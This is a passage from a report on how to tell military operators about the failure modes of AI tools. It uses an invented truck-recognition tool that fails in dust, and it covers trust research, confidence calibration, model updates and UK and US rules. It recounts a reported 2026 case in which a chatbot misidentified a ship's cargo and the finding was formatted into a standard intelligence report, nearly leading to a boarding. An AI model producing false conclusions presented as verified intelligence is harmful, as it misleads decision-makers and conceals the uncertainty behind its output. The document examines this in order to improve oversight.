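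Unlike rates, counts hold only for one mix of traffic. Near an army depot, half of the 1,000 trucks might be military. In dust the tool would then mark 275 military trucks and 30 civilian ones, so nine marks in ten would be right, although its recall and false-mark rate had not changed. An operator who moved there still expecting one mark in six to be right would ignore good marks. The brigade should write the assumed traffic on the statement and work out new counts for each sector.

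The counts are also less certain than they look. The confidence interval for the false-mark rate in dust allows for between 22 and 123 false marks. If recall stays at 55%, between one in three and one in twelve marks is right. "About one in six" is precise enough for operators, who would do the same thing at either end of that range, but the testers should keep the range in their records.

In dust, 9 of the 930 unmarked trucks are military, so an operator who inspected them all would look at about 100 trucks for each one the tool had missed. She doesn't have time for that. The better version therefore has her examine only the marked trucks, get another view of the road, and not report it as clear.

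### What people do with the information

The closest military experiment on telling users about a system's errors concerns friendly fire. With some identification devices, a unit on a soldier's rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on another soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed. The soldier has to judge what the lack of a reply means, just as the brigade's operator has to judge what the lack of marks on a road means.

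Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, had 24 people use a simulated device of this kind at different levels of reliability, and told half of them the level. The researchers measured reliance by how readily each person fired. If the device's silence means an enemy with probability p, and shooting a friend is as bad as failing to shoot an enemy, the best rule is to fire when what one sees is at least (1 − p)/p times as likely for an enemy as for a friend. This threshold is a quarter when p is 80% and a half when p is two thirds, so someone with a more reliable device needs less visual evidence to fire. The researchers compared each participant's behaviour with this rule to see whether she relied on the device too much or too little.

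Participants who knew the device's reliability adjusted to it better. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), which summarises the Canadian defence research project that included the experiment, reports that participants had difficulty estimating the reliability for themselves. Their trust was related to their beliefs about the device, and their reliance was related to their trust, but their beliefs and reliance had little direct connection. The experiment was small and used simulated targets, but it supports giving operators measured reliability figures. It did not test whether people can switch between two figures as dust comes and goes.

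People can also act on a disclosure without becoming more accurate. Hollands later worked on an aid that picks out targets automatically. In Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, he said that participants who knew of the aid's bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. They detected targets much better with the aid than without it, whatever its bias. But the quoted result doesn't rule out that participants who followed the aid's bias were repeating its errors.

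The wording around the figures also matters. Spain (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust*, had people search radar images for targets using an automated aid. When he described the aid as an expert, they raised more false alarms. A buyer should therefore delete phrases such as "combat-proven" from anything it hands to operators.

Many engineers would want to explain to operators why the tool fails. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) describes three studies of this with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma, who viewed slides of the terrain at nearby Fort Sill and decided, with advice from an automated aid, whether a camouflaged soldier was present. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained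 why it might err. Students given this explanation trusted and relied on the aid more.

The explanation raised reliance even when the aid did not deserve it, so this finding alone doesn't justify giving operators one. Knowing the reason for an error makes it easier to forgive, but may not help the operator foresee the next one. The better statement about dust therefore gives no reason, and the brigade doesn't know the reason anyway. A reason is worth adding if it helps the operator recognise other cases. For example, if the supplier found that the tool fails whenever something hides a truck's wheels, the operator could expect trouble in tall grass, although testers would still have to check.

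More recent experiments have focused on telling people when a system errs. Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, gave people short descriptions of how an AI performed on particular groups of cases. The 225 participants had to spot fake reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. The descriptions could make people more accurate by helping them notice more of the AI's failures and rely on it more where it performed well.

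Cabrera and colleagues followed three principles in writing their descriptions, and all three suit limitation statements. A description should be actionable, so that the reader knows whether to rely on the AI and how to override it. It should also be simple enough to remember, and significant, covering either a common behaviour or one with serious consequences. The poor statement about dust is simple and concerns something significant, but an operator could not act on it.

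*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar et al., 2023) added practice. Software searched for groups of cases in which people relied on an AI wrongly, and a language model described each group in words. People then worked through examples with feedback before the real task. This training raised accuracy by about 5% when the task was to spot traffic lights in blurred pictures of roads, but it brought no clear benefit when people answered general-knowledge questions with a chatbot's help. Advice on when to rely on the AI, given without the training, made people slower and less accurate. This is the most worrying result for a buyer who plans only to hand out a card, although the advice in the experiment appeared case by case, which a card's does not.

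None of these studies followed military operators through months of real work. A brigade that wants to know whether its statement works should watch what operators do after reading it. The US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, USAARL, reported in 2026 that aviators' stated trust in automation was not enough to predict how they used it. The aviators complied with the automation more when their workload was high. An operator who remembers the dust rule with one feed on her screen may not apply it with four, so the brigade should run its check with four.

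### Where to put it

The brigade now has a statement about dust and several places to put it, all with different readers.

A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model and records its intended uses and its test results, broken down by condition. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) proposed the format, and the Ministry of Defence has issued a template internally to help teams follow JSP 936. The complete results belong there, including every condition, the number of trucks behind each figure, the range of uncertainty and the version of the model. Testers, engineers and the next unit considering the tool will read the card. Operators have little reason to open it, so a buyer who has filed a thorough model card still has to tell them what was found.

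Manuals reach more people, and their writers have long graded notices by what is at stake. In American military manuals, a "warning" concerns injury or death, a "caution" concerns damage to equipment or loss of mission effectiveness, and a "note" gives useful information. Grading would make the brigade separate two failures that its statement combines. A false mark in dust could lead the artillery to fire on a farm lorry, which calls for a warning, while a missed convoy calls for a caution. But soldiers mostly read manuals on courses, and investigators read them after accidents. Writers also have an incentive to call everything a warning, because nobody gets into trouble for a heading that was too strong, and a reader who has already passed 40 warnings will probably skip the one about dust.

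In a briefing, a shift leader can choose what matters that day. If it has not rained for a week, she can leave out snow, point to the two unpaved roads on the map and read the dust statement aloud. The commander can listen too, and notice if the action conflicts with a standing order. But briefings leave no written record. In the invented case, the operator who arrived over the summer had missed every briefing about snow, and people who had heard them the previous winter may have left. Having the shift leader read from a printed card kept beside the screen would solve most of this problem.

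A notice on the screen would be hardest to miss, because it would appear when operators needed it. In another experiment that Bryant summarises, researchers compared ways of displaying how reliable the rifle device's answers were. Participants told friend from enemy better with a symbol that faded as reliability fell. They also relied on the device more appropriately when the display combined its answer and its reliability than when it showed them separately. The truck tool could fade its marks in the same way if its software could recognise dust. If the software missed some dust, an operator would see strong marks and assume the air was clear, so testers would also have to measure the notice's errors.

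Training on failure cases takes the most time and probably changes behaviour the most. Trainers have to choose the clips carefully, because in ordinary autumn video the tool misses about as many trucks in clear air as in dust, which hides its higher miss rate in dust from a trainee. If the trainers instead show 20 military trucks in dust and 20 in clear air, she will see about nine misses in dust and one in clear air. They should ask her to predict the tool's marks before each clip and give her the answer right after it. The lesson should end with video in normal proportions, or she may think the tool fails as often in service as it did in class.

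*What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems*, another card from the discussion tool that Dstl helped to make, summarises a 2018 paper in which the philosophers Heather Roff and David Danks argue for deeper training. They distinguish trust based on consistent behaviour from trust based on understanding someone's values and dispositions. They think the first may be enough for simple tools, but that operators of weapons that learn and adapt need something closer to the second, and should be trained in how the weapon makes decisions. For a recogniser whose weights stay fixed between updates, a day spent watching clips of failures seems a better use of an operator's time, since even the engineers cannot say how the weights lead to a miss in dust. Roff and Danks have a stronger case for a system that changes while in use, because its list of known failures may be out of date by the time the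 operator learns it.

### What the rules require

British rules entitle operators to be told where a system works, but are much less clear about whether teams must also tell them how it fails. Paragraph 75 of the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 covers the operating context, but the risk owner is the only person teams must tell about the remaining vulnerabilities and failure modes in paragraphs 81 and 82.

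Whether the brigade's operators would be told about dust therefore depends on how someone defines the operating domain. Because the tool passed its autumn trial overall, the brigade might describe the approved domain as "roads by day, in autumn". That domain includes dust, so the misses count as a failure mode, and only the risk owner has to know. But if the testers treat dust as a separate environment, the tool's poor results there put dust outside the approved domain, and the team must tell the operators so. Even then, nobody has to tell them what the tool does in dust or how to respond.

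The provisions on training close part of this gap. In paragraph 129, the ministry calls it essential that training cover a wide variety of scenarios, including edge cases that strain people and machine and make them fall back on other ways of working. This is meant to help users understand a system's behaviour and limitations and adjust their trust to the conditions. The paragraph contains neither "must" nor "should", so a team in a hurry could argue about how binding it is. In paragraph 130, the ministry says only that teams "should" consider limitations when they analyse training needs.

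Paragraph 61 gives teams a stronger basis for telling operators what was found. It requires them to identify every group that interacts with the system and work out how much each needs to understand to do so responsibly. It would be hard to argue that an operator can use the truck tool responsibly without knowing how dust affects it. The risk owner's duty to warn everyone involved when uncertainty is considerable fits less well, because the testers are fairly certain about a failure they have measured.

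The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons is more direct, at least in its January 2023 version. The armed services must set up training, tactics and doctrine so that operators and commanders understand what a system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an adversary interferes. Designers must make the controls readily understandable to trained operators and give those operators clear feedback on the system's status. These duties apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. They probably don't cover a tool that only draws marks on a screen, although they could if the tool is part of a weapon that presents targets to a gunner.

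None of these rules, in either country, prescribes a written statement for each known failure that gives its sign and the action to take. A buyer can add this requirement with one sentence in its own procedures: "For every failure mode that the risk owner accepts, the project team shall give operators a limitation statement before first use, or record why it has not." The final clause matters because there are sometimes good reasons not to tell operators.

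### Disuse, unread lists and leaks

Commanders may reasonably worry that operators who hear about failures will stop using the tool. The invented figures show how much disuse would cancel the benefit of a warning. For an operator who finds 80% of military trucks unaided, a warning about dust raises the share she finds with the tool from 91% to 93.5%. If the warning also makes her ignore the tool for a share x of the trucks in clear air, her overall figure falls to 93.5 − 13.5x per cent, and she finds fewer trucks than she would without the warning once x exceeds about 18%. If she is only as good as the brigade's analysts, who find 82% in clear air and 62% in dust, the threshold is about 6%.

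So a carelessly worded warning could easily lose the brigade more trucks than it saves. The remedy is to tell operators in the same warning where the tool works, for instance: "In clear air the tool finds 19 of every 20 military trucks. Keep using it there." The findings of Cabrera and colleagues are encouraging here, because part of the improvement came from people relying on the AI more where it was accurate. Saying nothing wouldn't protect the operators' trust for long, because they would see the tool mark farm lorries in dust. In the study by Dzindolet and colleagues, students lost trust even in reliable aids after unexplained errors. The sums above also leave out false marks. In dust, about 59 of every 70 marks are wrong, and an operator who distrusts them may prevent a strike on a civilian.

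Another objection is that operators won't read a long list, and nothing in the research above suggests that they would. People often write such lists for other readers. A supplier that fears a lawsuit, for example, benefits from listing every conceivable weakness because it can later show that it disclosed the relevant one. The brigade can keep the complete list in the model card and put only a few statements on the card beside the screen. A failure belongs on the card beside the screen if it is common this season or could kill someone, and if the operator can see the condition that causes it and do something about it. A warning about snow, for example, is removed in May. A failure with no visible sign goes to the commander, who can restrict the tool, and to the supplier.

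Sooner or later, a failure that the brigade left off the operator's card will do harm, and an investigator will find that the model card listed it. The brigade should therefore record why it left each failure out. Some of these reasons will look better than others, but an operator with 40 statements beside her screen would probably have missed the relevant one anyway.

Secrecy is the most serious objection. An enemy who learned from a lost card or a prisoner that the tool fails in dust could tell his drivers to bunch up or drag branches behind their trucks. The Ministry of Defence requires teams to consider security when they help people understand a system. Where teams have good reason not to reveal everything, it recommends finding other ways to give people sufficient understanding. A model trained on classified data must also be classified at least as highly as the data, and its weaknesses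 may end up in documents that some operators are not cleared to read.

How much an enemy gains from learning of a weakness depends on the weakness. Convoys on dry roads raise dust whether or not their drivers know about the tool, so the brigade loses little if the dust statement leaks. It would lose more if the enemy learned of the tarpaulin trick that the brigade's red team might discover. A tarpaulin costs almost nothing, the enemy may not have thought of it, and one captured card could show them how to hide every truck on the road. But if the brigade withheld the trick entirely, operators would mistake covered trucks for harmless ones. The brigade can instead tell operators, without giving the reason, to look closely at a few trucks of every type each hour, marked or not, and to report any with covered cabs. It can explain the reason in a spoken briefing to those cleared for it.

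Keeping a weakness secret also becomes less useful over time, because an enemy can learn a good deal by watching which convoys get through. Once the enemy has noticed the weakness, the brigade is hiding it only from its own operators. A decision to withhold a weakness should therefore expire after a set period, perhaps three months, unless the risk owner justifies it again.

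## Keeping operators informed while the system is in use

A limitation statement describes one version of a system in the conditions that testers examined, and it informs only the people who read it. In the invented example, even a well-written card beside the screen may no longer apply if dust rises during a drone flight or the supplier replaces the model overnight. A mark on the screen can also end up in a report to an officer who has never heard of the truck tool and may not see the brigade's card.

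### When conditions change during a task

An operator watching four feeds may not notice that the road in one of them has dried out. Software can help by showing the tool's confidence in each mark, or by displaying a notice when the picture lies outside the operating domain. The Ministry of Defence recommends that models give measures of uncertainty that the people concerned can understand, which may mean showing an operator something different from what an engineer sees.

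A recogniser's confidence usually comes from a short calculation. For each vehicle, the model produces a raw score for every label it knows, and a formula called softmax turns these scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. If "military truck" scores 4 and "other vehicle" scores 1, the confidence in "military truck" is

e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹) ≈ 0.95

Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 24 and 21 would give the same 95%. The formula cannot show that a vehicle looks like nothing in the training footage. A snow plough still gets two scores, and if the score for "military truck" is 3 points higher, the operator sees a wrong mark with 95% beside it. Training also tends to make models overconfident, because the loss keeps falling as the scores move further apart, even after the model labels every training example correctly.

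Engineers can correct for general overconfidence by dividing the raw scores by a constant before they apply the formula. They choose the constant using video that the model has not trained on, so that about nine in ten of the marks shown at 90% are right. With a constant of 2, the 95% above becomes 82%. But if they chose the constant using video of summer roads, the calculation does not adjust it for snow. After a change of sensor, the US Air Force's experimental missile recogniser was right about a quarter of the time, although its confidence was 90%.

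An operator also sees confidence figures only for the vehicles the tool marks. In dust, the invented tool leaves 9 of every 20 military trucks unmarked, so she sees no figure for them. The supplier could add faint marks for vehicles just below the threshold. She could then check those vehicles, but the tool would also mark many more farm lorries.

The simplest alert about the operating domain relies on the drone's instruments rather than its picture. A small program can compare the drone's height, position and clock with the approved limits and display a notice when one is exceeded. It will rarely be wrong about height or sunset, but it can't warn about dust because the brigade's drones carry no instrument that measures it.

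To detect dust, the software has to analyse the image itself. A recogniser converts each frame into a long list of numbers that summarises the features the model responds to. The software can store the lists for the training frames, measure the distance from a new frame's list to the nearest stored one, and raise an alert when that distance is greater than for 99% of ordinary frames. Developers can also train several models separately and have the software raise an alert when their outputs conflict.

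Both methods can fail to warn operators when they most need a warning. The list of numbers leaves out whatever the model has learned to ignore, which may include dust. Models trained on the same summer footage may all make the same mistake in snow.

They can also raise too many alerts. If the software checks one frame a second during an eight-hour shift, it checks 28,800 frames, and a cut-off that 1% of ordinary frames exceed would produce 288 false alerts. The supplier could have the notice appear only when most frames in a whole minute look unfamiliar, but a truck that crosses the picture in ten seconds may be gone by then. The operator therefore still needs to watch for the sign on her card, dust hiding the wheels, and should treat the notice as an additional check.

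In Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson's (2011) study of a simulated rifle device, one symbol showing both the device's answer and its reliability worked better than two separate symbols. A live display like this is most valuable when reliability changes quickly. If the probability that no reply means an enemy falls from 80% to 50%, the firing rule for such devices requires four times as much visual evidence, and a soldier who heard only the morning's figure would fire too readily. Software in the field has to estimate the reliability it displays, though, whereas researchers set it themselves in a simulation.

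This problem is harder to solve for language models. A supplier can ask the model how sure it is, but the reply is only more generated text. The supplier can also use the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer, but these mix doubt about the facts with doubt about the wording. For example, a model may divide the probability between "lorry" and "truck", even though both words describe the same vehicle. A third method is to ask the same question 20 times and count how often the answers agree. This exposes guesses that vary, but not a mistake the model makes every time.

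Even a good figure helps only if people use it well. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (2025), a report from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, deals with analysts who use such models to weigh evidence. According to the report, it remains unclear how analysts engage with the uncertainty shown in a model's output, and how far this affects their trust in the model and reliance on it. The report proposes research on these questions but does not yet give buyers an answer.

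A buyer can at least check the model's confidence figures on its own tasks. It might ask the model 200 questions with known answers, worded as its staff would word them, and group the answers by stated confidence. If 100 answers are marked 90% confident and only 60 of them are right, the buyer should tell operators that "90%" means about six in ten. The check has to cover each type of task, because the confidence figures could be accurate for translations but not for identifying a ship's cargo.

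### When the supplier changes the system

An update can make an operator's knowledge of a system out of date without changing anything she sees. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts which patients will have to return to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients. Because she doesn't know this, she may make the wrong decision for some of them.

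The researchers tested the idea with the assembly-line game in which workers learn when an AI adviser called Marvin is wrong. Halfway through the 150 rounds, they replaced Marvin, which had been right 80% of the time, with a version that was right 85% of the time. For one group of workers, the new version made errors on the same kinds of object as before. For another, its errors were a subset of the old ones, for instance only small blue squares instead of all blue squares. For a third, it made errors on objects that the old version had got right.

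Workers in the third group had to learn Marvin's errors again, and they did worse than workers whose Marvin had never improved. An update that introduced no new errors improved results. The payments made new errors expensive, but a false mark that reaches the artillery surely has serious consequences too. An operator would take longer than these workers to recover, because she seldom finds out whether she chose well.

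Bansal and colleagues then tested whether ordinary training produces such new errors. They trained models to predict whether convicts would reoffend, patients would die in hospital or borrowers would fail to repay, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set improved performance every time. But the compatibility score, defined as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right, ranged from only 40% to 76%. The exact scores deserve some caution, because the paper's formula doesn't match its description of when the score would be zero, and few suppliers multiply their training data by 25 in one update. The general finding is easier to accept, because an ordinary loss function doesn't depend on what the previous version got right.

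A supplier can train an updated model to avoid new errors on examples that the old version got right. The researchers did this by adding a penalty D to the ordinary loss L and training the new model to minimise L + λD, where D is the same loss counted only on those examples. A larger λ penalises new errors more heavily. Raising it at first made updates more compatible with little loss of performance, but beyond a certain point, further gains in compatibility reduced performance. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), the longer account of the study, reports that developers could make this trade-off across different datasets. A buyer could ask for this kind of training in the contract, although a company that resells another firm's language model may be unable to retrain it.

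*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) takes the idea further by fitting each update to an individual user. The gains varied widely between users. Personalized updates would also suit a brigade badly, because operators with different versions of the tool could no longer share a card or take over each other's shifts.

An update can look like a clear improvement and still do harm, as the invented truck tool shows. Suppose that 100 of the 900 military trucks filmed in clear air passed at dusk (the last half-hour before sunset), and that the old version found 95 of them. The supplier retrains the model on dusty video, and the new version is much better in dust but misses more trucks at dusk. The operator recognises 80% of military trucks unaided in any conditions.

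| Military trucks found | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| In clear air, full daylight (800) | 760 | 760 |
| In clear air, at dusk (100) | 95 | 65 |
| In dust (100) | 55 | 95 |
| Tool alone (1,000) | 910 | 920 |
| Operator who follows the tool except in dust | 935 | 905 |
| Operator who follows the new version except at dusk | | 935 |

The update raises the tool's recall from 91% to 92%, an improvement the supplier can truthfully advertise. But the operator who still follows her old card overrides the tool in dust, where it now outperforms her, and trusts it at dusk, where it no longer does. Her recall falls from 93.5% to 90.5%, and a new card brings it back to 93.5%.

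A well-informed operator using the new version finds 15 more of every 100 trucks in dust and 15 fewer of every 100 at dusk. The update therefore helps only when more trucks pass in dust than at dusk, so it might be worth installing in August but not in November.

The compatibility score would not have revealed this. If the new version misses only 30 of the 910 trucks that the old one found, all at dusk, it still scores 97%. The brigade would learn more by running both versions on the same saved video and listing the trucks that only the old version found. Anyone who read the list would see that all 30 were driving in low light.

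Operators should help with that comparison. The Ministry of Defence requires project teams to involve users in testing software updates and retrained systems. An operator who knows that convoys tend to move in the evening will ask how the tool performs at dusk, while an engineer who has seen good results in dust may not think to ask. The brigade should also print the version number on the card and have the tool show its version number on the screen, so that anyone can see when the two differ.

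### What should trigger a new test

Paragraph 172 of JSP 936 covers retesting after an update, but a system can also become less reliable without being updated. Paragraph 179 therefore requires monitoring of the environment, to check that the system is still within its operating domain, and paragraph 180 requires monitoring of its performance. How often to do each is to be judged in context. Where AI supports important or risky decisions, the Ministry of Defence also recommends that a subject expert carry out additional checks on its output.

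Paragraph 181 concerns systems that their owners intend to modify. It requires procedures that keep the systems' behaviour acceptable. These should include steps to make sure people understand and manage any change in risk, but the paragraph doesn't specify which people. The brigade could include the operators by deciding in advance what should happen after each event, as in this invented plan.

| Event | What to test | What operators get |
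|---|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model or its threshold | Both versions on the same saved video, in every condition on the card | A new card before the change, beginning with whatever has become worse |
| The brigade fits a new camera or radio link | The tool on video from the new equipment | A notice that the old figures may not hold |
| Snow falls for the first time, or the brigade moves to another sector | New video from those roads | "Not tested here" at once, and figures when testers have them |
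| A weekly check finds more misses than chance would explain | The missed trucks, grouped by condition | A warning if the condition is visible, otherwise a restriction on use |
| Several operators report the same unexpected error | A staged repeat of the error | A reply to those who reported it, and a new statement if the test confirms it |

The weekly check can be small. Analysts search some of the video without seeing the tool's marks until they have found 40 military trucks in clear air, then count how many of these the tool missed. With a recall of 95%, they should expect two misses. Six or more would occur by chance in about 1.4% of weeks, which is less than once a year on average, so six is a reasonable threshold for investigating. If recall has fallen to 80%, a single week's check has an 84% chance of reaching that threshold. The trucks that analysts find are probably the easier ones,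 so the check will overstate recall, but it should still reveal a large fall.

The brigade should issue a new card when a result changes what operators should do, or when it is no longer safe to rely on the system in a condition, such as dusk, where they had relied on it. If recall in dust rises from 55% to 58%, operators should do what they did before, so they don't need a new card, and they will soon stop reading one that changes every week.

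### When a result reaches people who never saw the warning

The operator might report "four military trucks on the northern road" to her commander without mentioning that the tool marked the trucks in dusty conditions, or that she could not see them clearly. Her commander passes the report to the artillery, where nobody who reads it has seen the card.

Something similar reportedly happened in the US military, with far more at stake. CNN broke the story on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). An intelligence report that circulated in the spring, during the war with Iran, claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

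An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest, which came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the system combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

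The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* recounts that armed personnel were getting ready to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely. They discovered that the analyst had prepared it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They stopped the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

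All of this comes from four people whom CNN did not name, as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) shows. The quotes calling the report "entirely false" and saying the episode "almost started a war" are also anonymous. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command answered CNN's questions. Many outlets repeated CNN's account, but that does not make it more reliable.

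CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that nobody has disclosed what checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation.

The retellings also differ on who combined the open and secret intelligence. In Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the chatbot did, while in The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst gave the chatbot the mixture. This affects the remedy, because an analyst who chose the material could have listed it in the report, but an analyst whose chatbot found it in government databases may not have known what the conclusion was based on.

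If the account is broadly right, the second use of AI did as much damage as the first. A chatbot's answer on a screen invites some doubt, at least from people who know that chatbots make things up, but the standard format hid the chatbot's involvement. Military officials trust documents in that format, according to Știrile ProTV's Romanian-language report *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*. Even if the analyst had been thoroughly trained on the chatbot's weaknesses, that training could not have helped a commander who did not know that anyone had used one.

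The report may also have seemed better supported than it was. Commanders reasonably give more weight to a conclusion that signals intelligence and open sources both support. But if a chatbot combined the sources, the agreement may exist only in its answer. Someone has to go back to each source and check whether it supports the conclusion by itself.

The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, had already studied how to communicate such uncertainty. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines how analysts should present ministers and senior officials with "AI-enriched intelligence", meaning any insight derived partly or wholly from machine learning. Two British intelligence bodies, GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, commissioned the work. Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers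 held interviews and focus groups across government and ran a tabletop exercise in which senior officials responded to AI-enriched intelligence in a fictional scenario.

The officials' knowledge of AI varied greatly. They generally trusted AI more to identify events than to work out causes, and trusted its findings more when non-AI sources confirmed them. Trusting AI to identify events would not have protected the commanders in the case of the ship, because the chatbot made an identification error. A preference for non-AI confirmation would have protected them if anyone had told them that AI was involved.

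Hughes and colleagues recommend standard wording for describing the limitations of AI, and guidance on when an assessment must mention that analysts used it. They want the main text to remain readable for people without technical training, with details of the system's performance available on request. Officials should be able to get a short expert briefing on the limitations of intelligence produced with AI before making high-stakes decisions based on it. The intelligence body that produces an assessment, not the minister who reads it, would remain responsible for judging accuracy and error rates.

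These proposals are sensible, but the study records what officials said and how they responded in an exercise, so it does not show that the proposals prevent bad decisions. It also concerns strategic decisions in London, where there may be an hour for a briefing, while a commander with aircraft in the air may have minutes. The researchers also see a danger in avoiding AI, because analysts who cannot search all the available material may miss a threat.

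A label on a report that involved AI should state what the AI did and who has checked it. More than 1.3 million people had used the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform within five months, according to TechRadar. At that scale, a label that said only that AI was involved could soon appear on most documents, and readers would then learn little from it. It would also not distinguish a report whose author used AI to correct the spelling from one whose central claim came from a chatbot.

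For the invented truck tool, the operator could write: "Four trucks on the northern road, marked as military by software, in dust, not confirmed by eye. About one such mark in six is right." The artillery officer then knows that he needs another look before he fires. The words "not confirmed by eye" must stay in the report each time someone shortens it, so the brigade should give them a required field in its message format. With the same field, the analyst in the CNN story would have had to write down where the cargo identification came from.

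### Getting reports back from operators

Operators see the system in more conditions than any tester does, and some of what they see should lead to new tests and warnings. According to the Ministry of Defence, a typical objective when planning an AI project is to establish how the team will monitor the system's performance throughout its life and report it (paragraph 135). The paragraph doesn't specify who should receive the reports or what they must do with them.

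An operator should be able to make a useful report in seconds. In the brigade, she could press a key to save the last 30 seconds of video with the marks, time, place, drone's height and tool version, then add one line about what looked wrong. The report should go to a named person on the buyer's team, who decides whether to warn other operators at once, ask for a test or contact the supplier. If it went only to the supplier, the company would be left to decide whether its own product had failed. A report sent only up the chain of command might stop with a commander who can restrict the tool but cannot get it fixed.

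Operators will report many false marks but hardly any missed trucks, so anyone relying on their reports would think false marks were almost the only problem. The brigade can correct for this by using other evidence. For example, when a patrol meets a convoy that nobody had reported, someone should retrieve the drone video of that road and check whether the tool failed to mark the trucks.

Counts of reports can also mislead. If one unit sends ten reports and another sends two, the first may only have flown more often, or its commander may encourage reporting. The buyer needs to know the hours flown in each condition before it can compare the counts. It should also reply to each operator who reports a failure, even if only to say that the failure is already on the list, because people who never hear back tend to stop reporting.

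When the brigade passes reports on to the supplier, it might hand over half the clips for each kind of failure and keep the rest for its own tests. Some video will be too secret to share, so the supplier will have to work from a description. The supplier should in turn tell the brigade about failures that other customers have found, as its contract requires.

Little is publicly known about whether operators' reports reach buyers and suppliers, or how often they lead to a change. A source in the CNN story said the error about the ship was not isolated and similar inventions had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence community, according to The Indian Express. If so, people had noticed such errors before September, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether anyone collected them, told the supplier or warned other analysts. Officials also told CNN there was no single set of guidelines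 for using these tools. Without a common place to send reports, each unit may have to discover the same failure for itself.
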